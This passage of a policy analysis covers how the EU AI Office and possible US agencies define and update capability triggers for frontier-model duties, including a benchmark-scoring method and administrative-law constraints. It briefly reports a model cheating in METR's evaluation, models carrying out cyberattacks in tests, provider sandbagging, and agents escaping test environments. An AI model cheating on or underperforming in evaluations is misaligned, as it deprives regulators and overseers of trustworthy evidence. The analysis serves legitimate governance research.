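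According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how providers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. Several leading companies had just disclosed that their models had carried out cyberattacks during tests.

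About ten companies with the most advanced models received the safety questions, Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Another group received questions about copyright. The Commission contacted OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. It also sent the companies guidance on how outside evaluation should work. This gives the Commission influence over the test, because a provider that has just received a formal request has good reason to follow the guidance even if no law obliges it to. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

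The Office is also trying to influence who does the testing. At a workshop in July, it presented evaluation experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Its report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, came out on 21 October. Under the proposal, evaluators should know the field they test and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants asked for clearer criteria on finance and management, and the Office warned that its views may change.

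As far as public records show, the Commission had not designated a model under Annex XIII or announced an evaluation under Article 92 by early December 2026. It also does not seem to have published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires. The Act allows the Commission to protect trade secrets in the list, but without the list outsiders can't tell which companies notified the Commission of a model, which argued for an exception and which of those arguments succeeded.

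### Speed and expertise

This division of work lets each decision change at its own pace. Companies can replace a saturated benchmark in their frameworks within weeks, and the Commission can revise the trigger for the legal duties without new legislation. The legislature still sets the general aim and can object to the Commission's changes. A fixed list of tests in Article 55 could have become outdated as quickly as SWE-bench Verified did.

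The arrangement also puts decisions near the people who understand the models. Providers have the computing power, the full model and staff who work with it every day. Virkkunen told TVN24 that evaluation is becoming harder as models advance and takes talent, expertise and enough time. The AI Office can draw on the panel's 60 experts and has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser.

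The record on speed is mixed, however, because a power to act quickly helps only when the institution has rules ready to adopt. The Commission adopted its evaluation rules 13 days before its powers began, and they took effect eight days after. Requirements for outside evaluators were still a proposal in October 2026, more than 14 months after providers' duties began.

### Industry influence and thin review

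Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces. Providers partly decide what compliance and safety mean. They decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and the law does not require them to disclose these as decisions. A company can therefore accurately report every test it ran without explaining why it ran no more.

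A duty to follow the "state of the art" doesn't solve this, because much of the best practice in testing frontier models comes from the companies that build them. The duty mainly constrains companies that lag behind, and a leader that tests poorly may still meet it if its rivals test no better.

Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Martino Lena considers this access a necessary first step and suggests adding a public taxonomy that would make the companies' choices visible without dictating them. The AI Office could then compare, for example, the point at which two companies stopped looking for a dangerous ability. Disclosure would make weak tests easier to spot, but the Office's staff would still have to read what companies disclosed and object. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding by the think tank Pour Demain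 that the Office's projected staffing looks inadequate.

Outsiders can supply some of the missing scrutiny. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes how companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the Commission if they believe its provider has broken the rules. People who work with providers can use a separate whistleblower tool. Whistleblowers are more likely than downstream companies to expose a badly designed test, because customers rarely see the tests.

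### A taskforce for evaluation standards

Before the code existed, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) proposed another remedy in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*. A vetted group of independent researchers within the AI Act's institutions would write and update standards for evaluating general-purpose models. Their working paper, which had not been formally peer reviewed, sets out four criteria for a good evaluation.

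*Internal validity* means that a result is true within the test setting and does not come from a flaw in the method. The paper cites an experiment in which a model's scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, varied across ten runs with the same wording. Standards could require large enough samples, statistical tests and evidence that the model was not trained on the questions.

*External validity* is how well a result holds outside the test. Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests, but did not account for users who remove the safeguards, which they can do cheaply by training the model further. Strong elicitation and advice from experts in the relevant danger would help. This criterion is probably the most important for a legal trigger, because the law aims to prevent actual harm and a test is only a proxy for it.

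*Reproducibility* means that other people get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. *Portability* means that different institutions can run the test on their own systems without rebuilding it. Portability matters more under the AI Act because providers, the AI Office and the Office's appointed experts may all test the same model. If each builds its own version of the test, their results may differ because of the software rather than the model.

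Paskov and colleagues suggest housing the taskforce in either the scientific panel or the Advisory Forum. The scientific panel already has the job of developing evaluation tools and methods. The Advisory Forum gives the Commission and the Board technical advice, and CEN, one of the European bodies that write harmonised standards, has a permanent seat on it. In either place, the taskforce would have to keep revising its work, because Paskov and colleagues warn that rigid standards could do harm in a field that changes so fast.

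Such a group could have been useful in a case like GPT-5.6 Sol. Another team could, in principle, reproduce each of METR's three estimates, so reproducibility alone would not determine which to use. With a common rule on cheating, written in advance, a regulator would not have to choose among them after seeing which one triggers the duty. However, the taskforce would not settle where a duty starts. Providers would still set their own risk tiers unless the Commission took over that decision too. The scoring system that the AI Office presented in July 2026 is narrower, since it concerns the qualifications and independence of testers, while the taskforce would write standards for the tests.

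## How could "high-impact capabilities" be turned into a score?

The AI Act covers models that match the most advanced ones, but it does not say how to measure the match. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), proposes combining a model's results on several public benchmarks into one number and comparing it with a reference model's. The arithmetic can be done in a spreadsheet, but choosing the benchmarks and the reference model is harder, and statistics cannot settle those choices.

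### From many benchmarks to one number

Benchmark results can be put in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. *Principal components analysis* (PCA) finds the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most, called the first principal component. Hobbhahn and colleagues treat a model's score on this component as a measure of its general capability.

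The regulator first calculates the mean *m* of each benchmark and a scale factor *s*, which reflects how widely the models' results spread. PCA then gives each benchmark a number *p*. If a model's result on a benchmark is *x*, its score is the sum over all benchmarks of

*p* × (*x* − *m*) / *s*

Subtracting each benchmark's mean and dividing by its scale stops a benchmark from dominating just because its results vary more. Hobbhahn and colleagues ran four benchmarks on 33 models and calculated a multiplier for each benchmark. To score a model, a provider writes each result as a fraction (73.5% as 0.735) and multiplies the MMLU-Pro result by 2.60, GPQA-diamond by 3.27, MATH-level-5 by 2.30 and HumanEval by 1.98. It then adds the four products and subtracts 5.25.

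MMLU-Pro tests broad knowledge with ten answer options per question. GPQA-diamond contains questions that can take an expert more than 30 minutes, MATH-level-5 is the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark, and HumanEval tests programming. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because its results vary least, so one percentage point there is a bigger step. After standardisation, the four benchmarks have nearly equal weights, between 23% and 26%. The weights reflect how the results move together and involve no judgement about which ability is dangerous.

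The link to training compute comes from earlier work. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed 77 openly available models from 21 families, such as Meta's Llama 2 models of different sizes. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation in benchmark results, and the first three explained about 97%. Within a family, the capability measure *S* rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute *C*:

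*S* ≈ *θ* × log(*C*) + *ν*

The numbers *θ* and *ν* differ between families because some developers get more ability out of each operation. One family might reach a given score with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP while another needs 10²⁵. A cut-off on the score would treat the two models alike, which a compute threshold cannot do. Hobbhahn and colleagues list no compute figures for their 33 models, so their study doesn't test this relationship. Their first component also explained less of the variation (69%), and the next two explained 18% and 6%.

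### The results for 33 models

To set the cut-off, the regulator picks a model it considers borderline and uses that model's score. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose OpenAI's GPT-4o for illustration, which gave a cut-off of 0.99. Nine of the 33 models reached it, including GPT-4o. The table shows seven of the 33.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score | Reaches the cut-off? |
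|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.792 | 0.662 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 3.107 | Yes |
| o1-preview | 0.813 | 0.717 | 0.730 | 0.951 | 2.792 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.763 | 0.551 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 1.827 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.993 | Yes (reference) |
| Mistral Large | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.942 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.732 | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.829 | 0.523 | No |
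| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.499 | 0.071 | 0.265 | 0.226 | −2.658 | No |

The choice of reference model greatly changes how many models qualify. Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic references than GPT-4o. Neither is in their table, but with o1-preview as the reference, only two of the 33 models would qualify.

The score and the compute threshold can also give different results. The Austrian regulator RTR estimates the training compute of Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. That is well above the Act's threshold, yet the model falls below the GPT-4o cut-off. Qwen2.5-72B, which is less than a fifth of its size, scores 1.108, which is above the cut-off. If regulators want to cover the most capable models, this difference is a reason to prefer the score.

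### An example with four models

Suppose a regulator has results in per cent for four invented models on three benchmarks, in science, maths and coding. The means are 60, 50 and 70 respectively, and the scale factors are 10, 10 and 5. The regulator weights science at 0.4 and the other two at 0.3 each, and uses model B as the reference. In the real method, PCA would supply the weights.

For model B, the standardised results are (62 − 60) / 10 = 0.2 in science, (60 − 50) / 10 = 1.0 in maths and (69 − 70) / 5 = −0.2 in coding. Its score is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.3 × (−0.2) = 0.32, which becomes the cut-off. Models A and B are covered.

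Now the regulator replaces maths with a benchmark of multi-step computer tasks, which has a mean of 30 and a scale factor of 10. The table gives the standardised results in brackets.

| Model | Science | Maths | Coding | Score with maths | Computer tasks | Score with computer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 (1.4) | 60 (1.0) | 77 (1.4) | 1.28 | 32 (0.2) | 1.04 |
| B (reference) | 62 (0.2) | 60 (1.0) | 69 (−0.2) | 0.32 | 28 (−0.2) | −0.04 |
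| C | 58 (−0.2) | 40 (−1.0) | 71 (0.2) | −0.32 | 44 (1.4) | 0.40 |
| D | 46 (−1.4) | 40 (−1.0) | 63 (−1.4) | −1.28 | 16 (−1.4) | −1.40 |

Model C moves from well below the cut-off to above it, although the model itself has not changed. The regulator also has to decide whether to keep the old cut-off of 0.32 or recalculate it from B, the reference model. If it keeps the old figure, A and C are covered but B is not. If it recalculates, all three are covered. Equal weights would give the same results, so PCA is not the reason C crosses the cut-off.

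Whether C should be covered depends on which matters more for the law's purpose, skill in mathematics or the ability to work through tasks on a computer. The regulator also has to choose how advanced the reference model should be and how often to replace it. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice of reference model to the enforcement authority, based on "legal, policy and risk considerations". They also offer a simplified version that scales every benchmark from 0 to 1 and lets the authority set the weights, which would at least make that choice visible.

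### Does the ranking hold up?

Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that the choice of benchmarks matters less than one might expect, because models tend to rank similarly on all of them. They tested this by removing benchmarks and models and adding random noise, then comparing the new ranking with the old one. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. Removing any single benchmark gave values between 0.91 and 0.93. Removing MMLU-Pro and HumanEval together gave 0.80, the lowest value for any pair.

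These values are high, but the order near the cut-off matters more to the law than the whole ranking. Thirty-three models form 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.913, the result without MMLU-Pro, means that 23 pairs changed order. A swap with the reference model changes who has legal duties, but a swap between two weak models does not. The study does not report how many models crossed the cut-off.

Mistral Large missed the cut-off by only 0.051, which an extra 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have closed. The smallest noise in the robustness test had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points on each benchmark. By the study's formula, independent errors of that size would typically move a model's score by about 0.13, more than twice Mistral's shortfall. Hobbhahn and colleagues say noise of this size is larger than the likely difference between common prompting methods, and they propose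 averaging three runs on most benchmarks. Even with averaging, a regulator would need a rule for models this close to the cut-off, such as further testing.

### Safeguards and their limits

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that a multi-disciplinary expert group oversee the choice of benchmarks. Each benchmark should measure general abilities or an ability that the others miss, and it should be widely accepted, for instance by having more than 100 citations. It should also be public and require less than roughly $1,000 and three days of one skilled person's work. They concede that the signs of acceptance are arbitrary and can be cherry-picked, so they leave the final decision to whoever selects the benchmarks. Their full basket includes parts of SWE-bench Verified and of MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning work, but their worked example leaves both out and so provides little information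 about AI agents.

To limit costs, a provider would test in stages. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would take no further tests. The others would take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with illustrative minimums of 40% and 45%, and only models that passed would take the more expensive tests. None of the nine models above the GPT-4o cut-off would have stopped early. But a model that was excellent at hacking and weak on general knowledge could stop at the first stage.

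**Saturated benchmarks.** The regulator would review the benchmarks, cut-off and instructions every six months. A benchmark would count as saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of its maximum. That rule is easy to apply but can miss a benchmark with faulty questions, because no model may ever get near 100%. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore let the regulator lower the maximum. Six months can also be too long. OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified about four months after the study came out. Each review would also involve a political choice, because someone must decide which models are the "most advanced" before setting a cut-off to separate them from the rest. As the cut-off rises, older models would drop out of the category even though they are no less dangerous than before.

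**Missing scores.** The study filled a few gaps by *imputation*, which estimates a missing result from the model's other results and the pattern in the table. It does not mark which entries are estimates. One figure looks wrong. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, has 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly above o1-preview, but only 8.3% on MMLU-Pro. Ruan and colleagues also used imputation, for less than 1% of their data. That is reasonable in research, but in a legal test it would let a provider skip its model's best subject and receive an estimate based on its weaker ones. The regulator would do better to run the missing test itself.

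Scores can also differ because models are elicited differently. DeepSeek-R1 came 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer, and the paper describes its elicitation as broken. QwQ-32B-Preview probably had a similar problem. It scored 80.5% on HumanEval but 2.7% on MMLU-Pro, where blind guessing would give about 10%. Hobbhahn and colleagues want the regulator to publish exact instructions, including the prompt style and the number of runs, and perhaps ready-made software. This would make it harder for one provider to test less thoroughly than another. But identical instructions can still disadvantage some models. For example, a token limit disadvantages models that reason at length.

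A provider could deliberately underperform by training its model to fail the tests or by testing it half-heartedly. The proposal bans training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and relies on statistical checks and whistleblowers to find violations. The authority could also use hidden test questions. If the authority gets a substantially better result with the method the provider claims to have used, the authority's result replaces the provider's. Hobbhahn and colleagues add that a low score would hurt the provider's reputation with customers. That is a fair point about general benchmarks, which companies advertise, but it would not apply to a test of help with biological weapons, where a low score is good publicity.

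### Adding tests of danger

A general score can miss a model with one dangerous speciality. ESM3, a protein-design model, is below the compute threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it, because the model could help with some steps towards a biological weapon. A set of exam questions and programming tasks would not measure that ability.

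A companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), proposes a *dual trigger*. Classification would depend on general capability and on *safety benchmarks*, which test for harmful behaviour or dangerous skills. In the first tier, every general-purpose model would take a cheap capability test and quick checks for harmful manipulation and loss of control. Models that passed a minimum level of capability, or that were meant for high-risk fields such as medical diagnosis, would then take expensive tests of, for example, cyberattack skills or help with biological weapons.

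This saves money, but it weakens the case for the second trigger. Vanschoren wants safety benchmarks because a model with modest general ability may still be dangerous, yet such a model would usually leave the process before anyone tested it for weapons or hacking capabilities. ESM3 would get those tests only if someone had already identified biology as a sensitive field. Vanschoren also does not say whether a model must meet both triggers or only one. Requiring both would conflict with Article 51, under which high-impact capabilities are enough on their own.

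The safety tests are less mature. Vanschoren describes the benchmarks for cybersecurity as fairly advanced and those for manipulation and loss of control as early-stage. Some safety tests mainly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, not what it could do with its refusals removed. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests resistance to dangerous prompts in 12 areas, and many models fail more than 10% of the time.

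Combining safety benchmarks into a rating raises the same problem as the four-model example. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes software that rates models on the code of practice's four main risks, using 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. Changing the rule for combining results can change both a model's rating and how the models rank. For instance, a rule that counts only the worst result will flag a model with one serious weakness, while an average may hide that weakness.

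### What the Commission has adopted

The Commission does not appear to have adopted the score, the basket or the dual trigger. Article 51, in the version in force on 27 July 2026, still names no benchmark and keeps the 10²⁵ FLOP presumption. Both studies carry a notice that they do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position, and Hobbhahn and colleagues leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying models under the Act. The Joint Research Centre says only that the expert pool's work informed the July 2025 guidelines.

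A score could still be useful when a provider asks for an exception. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the guidelines let the provider base its case on the model's capabilities, and a standard basket would let the Commission compare these cases.

The criteria for designating models with systemic risk then moved down the Commission's list of priorities for 2026, according to an internal document that Bertuzzi (2026) reported on in February in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relays the same report, adds that a review of the compute threshold remained a priority and that it was uncertain whether the lower-ranked items would still come in 2026. The AI Office has kept working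 on evaluation, but for models already classed as having systemic risk. On 27 November 2026 it invited experts to a workshop on giving outside evaluators employee-like access to providers' models and staff, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

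## How far can a US agency define and change a trigger test?

The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold by delegated act, but no American agency has a comparable power over AI. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that no existing federal agency has authority to regulate the capabilities of general AI models. The aviation and drug regulators can regulate AI in aircraft or medical devices, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards but cannot penalise a company that ignores them. Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing military supplies. Nobody challenged the order in court before President Trump revoked it, but Mark and Scher consider the Defense Production Act too risky a basis for future regulation.

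A binding federal trigger test would therefore need a new statute. If Congress passed one and the Commerce Department wrote a test under it, a developer whose model crossed the threshold could sue. The court would ask whether Congress gave Commerce the power to define the trigger, whether the Constitution allows Congress to do so, and whether Commerce followed the required procedure.

### Did Congress give the agency the job?

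For 40 years, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them. That depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how well it reasoned and whether it has been consistent.

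*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. A federal energy law required the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" but defined the term in a way that left some cases open. In 2010 the department defined them as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. In 2011 the court upheld the department's definition because the statute was ambiguous and the department's reading was reasonable. Today the court would choose whichever of the two definitions fits the statute better, unless it found that Congress had implicitly left the choice to the department.

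An AI statute could cause the same dispute. Suppose it tells Commerce to set "testing requirements for frontier models" but doesn't tell it to define "frontier models". Commerce decides that a frontier model is one that solves 60% of the tasks in a certain cyber benchmark, and a developer replies that "frontier" means only the two or three best models in the world. Before 2024, Commerce would probably have won if the 60% threshold was reasonable. Now a judge might prefer the developer's reading, which would leave Commerce without a test.

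Congress can avoid this by expressly telling an agency to define the term, because *Loper Bright* leaves such instructions intact. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days to designate the models it covers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Act* (2026) would instead write 10²⁶ operations into the statute, leaving an agency much less to define.

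The wording also determines what the agency can change later. Authority to update "the compute threshold" would let Commerce change the number, but perhaps not switch to a cyber test if compute stopped being a good measure. Authority to define frontier models "by any appropriate criteria" would allow both, but it would also give unelected officials wide control over who has legal duties and invite a constitutional challenge.

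### May Congress hand over the decision?

Under the *nondelegation doctrine*, Congress may not give away the legislative power that the Constitution grants it. It may let an agency write rules if the statute provides an "intelligible principle", meaning enough guidance on the policy to pursue and the limits of the agency's power. Courts have accepted very general guidance, including an instruction to be "generally fair and equitable". The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935.

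*Legal Considerations*, written soon after the SB 1047 veto, warned that the Court might become stricter. Justice Gorsuch had argued in a 2019 dissent that Congress must make all the policy decisions and leave agencies only the details. The Court did not adopt this view in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), and kept its existing test by six votes to three. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the contributions that telecoms companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service, and the challengers argued that Congress had to cap the amount. The Court found enough guidance in the statute's description of the services to support and its requirement that funding be "sufficient".

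The ruling makes it much more likely that courts would uphold an AI statute that sets no passing score. If Congress can leave the size of a multibillion-dollar levy to an agency, it can probably let Commerce decide whether 60% or 70% on a benchmark shows a serious ability to help with cyberattacks. The statute would still have to specify the danger. Courts expect more guidance when the power is more consequential, so an instruction to test for "risk" without explaining the term would be harder to defend.

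Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected a plan that would have shifted electricity generation from coal to other sources. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency choose the "best system of emission reduction", but the Court held that this phrase did not permit the agency to restructure the energy market.

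Mark and Scher are certain that rules requiring approval before an AI release would count as a major question, because private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. An agency could not build such a regime on an old statute about product safety or military supplies. But a new statute that clearly provides for mandatory tests and delays would authorise one, without having to list each restriction the agency may impose. The major questions doctrine is therefore a much bigger obstacle to creating the first trigger evaluation than to replacing its benchmark later.

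### Did the agency follow the procedure?

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires most binding rules to go through *notice and comment*. The agency publishes a proposal, lets anyone comment, responds to the significant points and publishes a final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. *Legal Considerations* puts the time from the start of this process to the final rule at several months to several years.

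The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) also reviews the costs and benefits of important rules, including those that raise "novel legal or policy issues", as an AI trigger almost certainly would. It reviews the proposal and then the final rule, and each review can take 90 days.

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs another approval to put the same questions to ten or more people or companies. A reporting duty in a general rule counts as addressed to at least ten, even if it covers only the few companies that build frontier models. Mark and Scher say this process takes up to 208 days, but their total leaves out the last 60-day review in their own list of steps, which brings it to 268. An agency can run much of the process alongside notice and comment.

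An agency may skip notice and comment if it has "good cause" to find the procedure impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Agencies issued about a third of federal rules without prior notice, according to a 2012 Government Accountability Office review that Mark and Scher cite. Courts say they read the exception narrowly, but they have accepted it for security threats. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, aviation officials created a procedure for taking licences away from pilots who posed a security risk. They did not issue it until 2003, but an appeals court still agreed that waiting for comments would have left a dangerous gap. During the COVID-19 pandemic, however, a district court blocked the federal mask mandate on public transport, partly because it rejected the government's claim of good cause.

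A court can still strike down a rule that went through every step if the rule is *arbitrary and capricious*. Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), an agency must look at the relevant evidence and explain its choice. It may not ignore an important aspect of the problem or give a reason that contradicts its own evidence. If developers showed during the comment period that 30% of a benchmark's questions had wrong answers, Commerce could keep the benchmark only if it explained why the remaining questions were enough. It would also have to justify its scoring rule. If it counted cheating as failure, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, it would need a better reason than convention, since the choice could decide whether a model is covered.

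### Why a rule cannot adopt "the latest version"

An agency can't avoid amending its rule by requiring developers to take the latest version of a benchmark that an outside organisation maintains. Federal rules give legal force to outside documents, such as building codes, through *incorporation by reference*. The agency names the document in the rule instead of reprinting it, and the Director of the Federal Register must approve the reference. Under 1 CFR part 51, the approval covers only one edition, so later revisions have no legal force until the agency amends its rule.

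A federal rule that incorporates a fast-changing test fixes one version of it in law. For example, a rule that had incorporated METR's time-horizon tasks before the January 2026 revision would still use the old ones, even if METR had stopped running them. The regulations also require the incorporated document to be reasonably available to the people it affects, which is difficult for a held-out test.

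The restriction is sensible because a rule that automatically adopted every new version would let a private organisation change companies' legal duties without any decision by a public official. The Supreme Court objected to something similar in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), when it struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set working hours, and in some cases wages, for the whole industry.

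Private bodies may still do much of the work if an agency keeps control. In *Consumers' Research*, the challengers also objected that a private nonprofit calculated how much money the fund needed. The Court accepted the arrangement because the nonprofit only made recommendations and the FCC decided. In 2022, a federal appeals court used similar reasoning to strike down an arrangement in which a private authority wrote safety rules for horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission could only check those rules for consistency with the statute. Congress then gave the commission power to change the rules, and another appeals court upheld the amended law. An outside organisation could therefore design a cyber benchmark, run it and suggest a threshold, as long as the agency could reject or alter any of these.

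An agency might also write a general rule and list the current benchmark on its website as guidance, which needs no comment period. This works only if developers are free to use another test. If the score on the listed benchmark by itself determined whether a duty applied, a court would probably treat the list as a binding rule issued without the required comment period.

### Replacing a saturated cyber benchmark

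Suppose a Commerce rule delays the release of any model that solves at least 90% of the tasks in a hypothetical benchmark, CyberTest 1. When the rule took effect, only one model could do that. Now all the leading models score between 96% and 99%, but Commerce's experts think only two of them could break into a well-defended network. Commerce wants to switch to a harder benchmark, CyberTest 2, and delay only models that could break into such a network.

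The table shows how many months each route might take. The estimate for the ordinary route includes the 90-day maximum for each White House review, a 60-day comment period and a 30-day wait. The drafting times, the one-month emergency review and the terms of the fast statute are assumptions.

| Step | Ordinary rule | Good-cause rule | Fast procedure in the statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare tests, choose the threshold, write the reasons | 3 | 3 | 3 |
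| White House review of the proposal | 3 | 0 | 0 (exempt) |
| Public comment | 2 | 0 (afterwards) | 1 |
| Answer comments and write the final rule | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| White House review of the final rule | 3 | 1 | 0 (exempt) |
| Wait before the rule takes effect | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total months** | **15** | **4** | **5** |

Fifteen months can be most of a benchmark's useful life. SWE-bench Verified lasted about 18 months before OpenAI declared it no longer useful. If CyberTest 2 already existed when Commerce began the rulemaking and lasted as long, it would have at most about three months of useful life left when the rule took effect.

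The good-cause rule is the fastest, but Commerce would have trouble defending it. Courts are sceptical of emergencies that an agency could have foreseen, and benchmark scores usually rise publicly for months before they reach the maximum. In this example CyberTest 1 also covers too many models, so delay mainly costs companies money and does not endanger the public. Commerce would have a much better case if CyberTest 1 were missing dangerous models. If a court threw out the rule eight months after it took effect, CyberTest 1 would return and Commerce would still need 12 months to complete the ordinary steps. The switch would then take 24 months, nine more than if Commerce had used the ordinary route from the start.

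Paperwork approval could also delay either fast route. If CyberTest 2 required developers to report new information, Commerce could not penalise them for refusing until the White House budget office had approved the request. The office can approve requests quickly in an emergency, and Congress could exempt these requests from approval.

The third route takes a month longer than the second but is safer, because Commerce does not have to prove an emergency. Congress created the notice-and-comment requirement by statute, so it can shorten or remove it. For export controls it went further. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts Commerce's export rules from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on court review. Commerce has used this exemption to restrict sales of AI chips to China without waiting for comments. A similar exemption for AI tests would allow very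 fast updates, but a developer wrongly caught by a test would have little chance of getting it corrected in court.

A short statutory deadline does not reliably exempt an agency from procedural steps. The AI Kill Switch Act would require rules within 90 days of enactment, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). One White House review alone can take that long. Mark and Scher treat such a short deadline as an implied exemption from that review, but courts do not always accept a deadline as a reason to skip public comment. Congress would do better to write the exemptions into the statute.

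### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk, a government technology news service, reports that Commerce would have to regulate what the bill calls "covered foundation models", working with officials from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department and elsewhere. Before releasing a covered model or a substantially modified version, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the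 government missed its deadline.

The bill would probably pass the major questions test, since Congress itself would be requiring reviews before release. The dangers it names would also help it under the intelligible principle test. By contrast, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 on advanced AI security set up only voluntary access and ruled out mandatory licensing. *Loper Bright* would matter most for the meaning of "covered". If the final statute told Commerce to define the term and update the definition, a court would respect that. If it told Commerce only to regulate covered models, the dispute over small electric motors could recur.

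The bill separates the entry trigger from the escalation trigger. Commerce would decide which models need review, through regulations that would normally require notice and comment. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts military functions from that process, and Commerce might claim the exemption because the NSA and the Defense Department are involved, but a court could doubt that it covers duties on civilian companies. The NSA would then examine one model at a time. If the statute let it choose its own tests, it could replace a saturated benchmark between reviews without writing a rule. That would be faster, but developers would have less notice of what their models have to pass.

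The 60-day limit protects developers against an indefinite delay. Mark and Scher expect developers to argue that restricting a model's release restricts speech, and the limit may help the bill survive that First Amendment challenge. Courts accept some licensing systems that affect speech if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, judicial review is available and the government has to justify a refusal. However, a strict deadline limits the time for testing. If a model cheated as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation, the NSA would have at most 60 days to find a more reliable test before the developer could release the model.

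In mid-November the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee. Unless it becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

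### Senator Cantwell's framework

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a six-part framework on 7 October 2026. Under it, according to MeriTalk, NIST would write risk-based standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, including through cyberattacks, biological threats, loss of human control and agents that escape their test environments. Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards before release.

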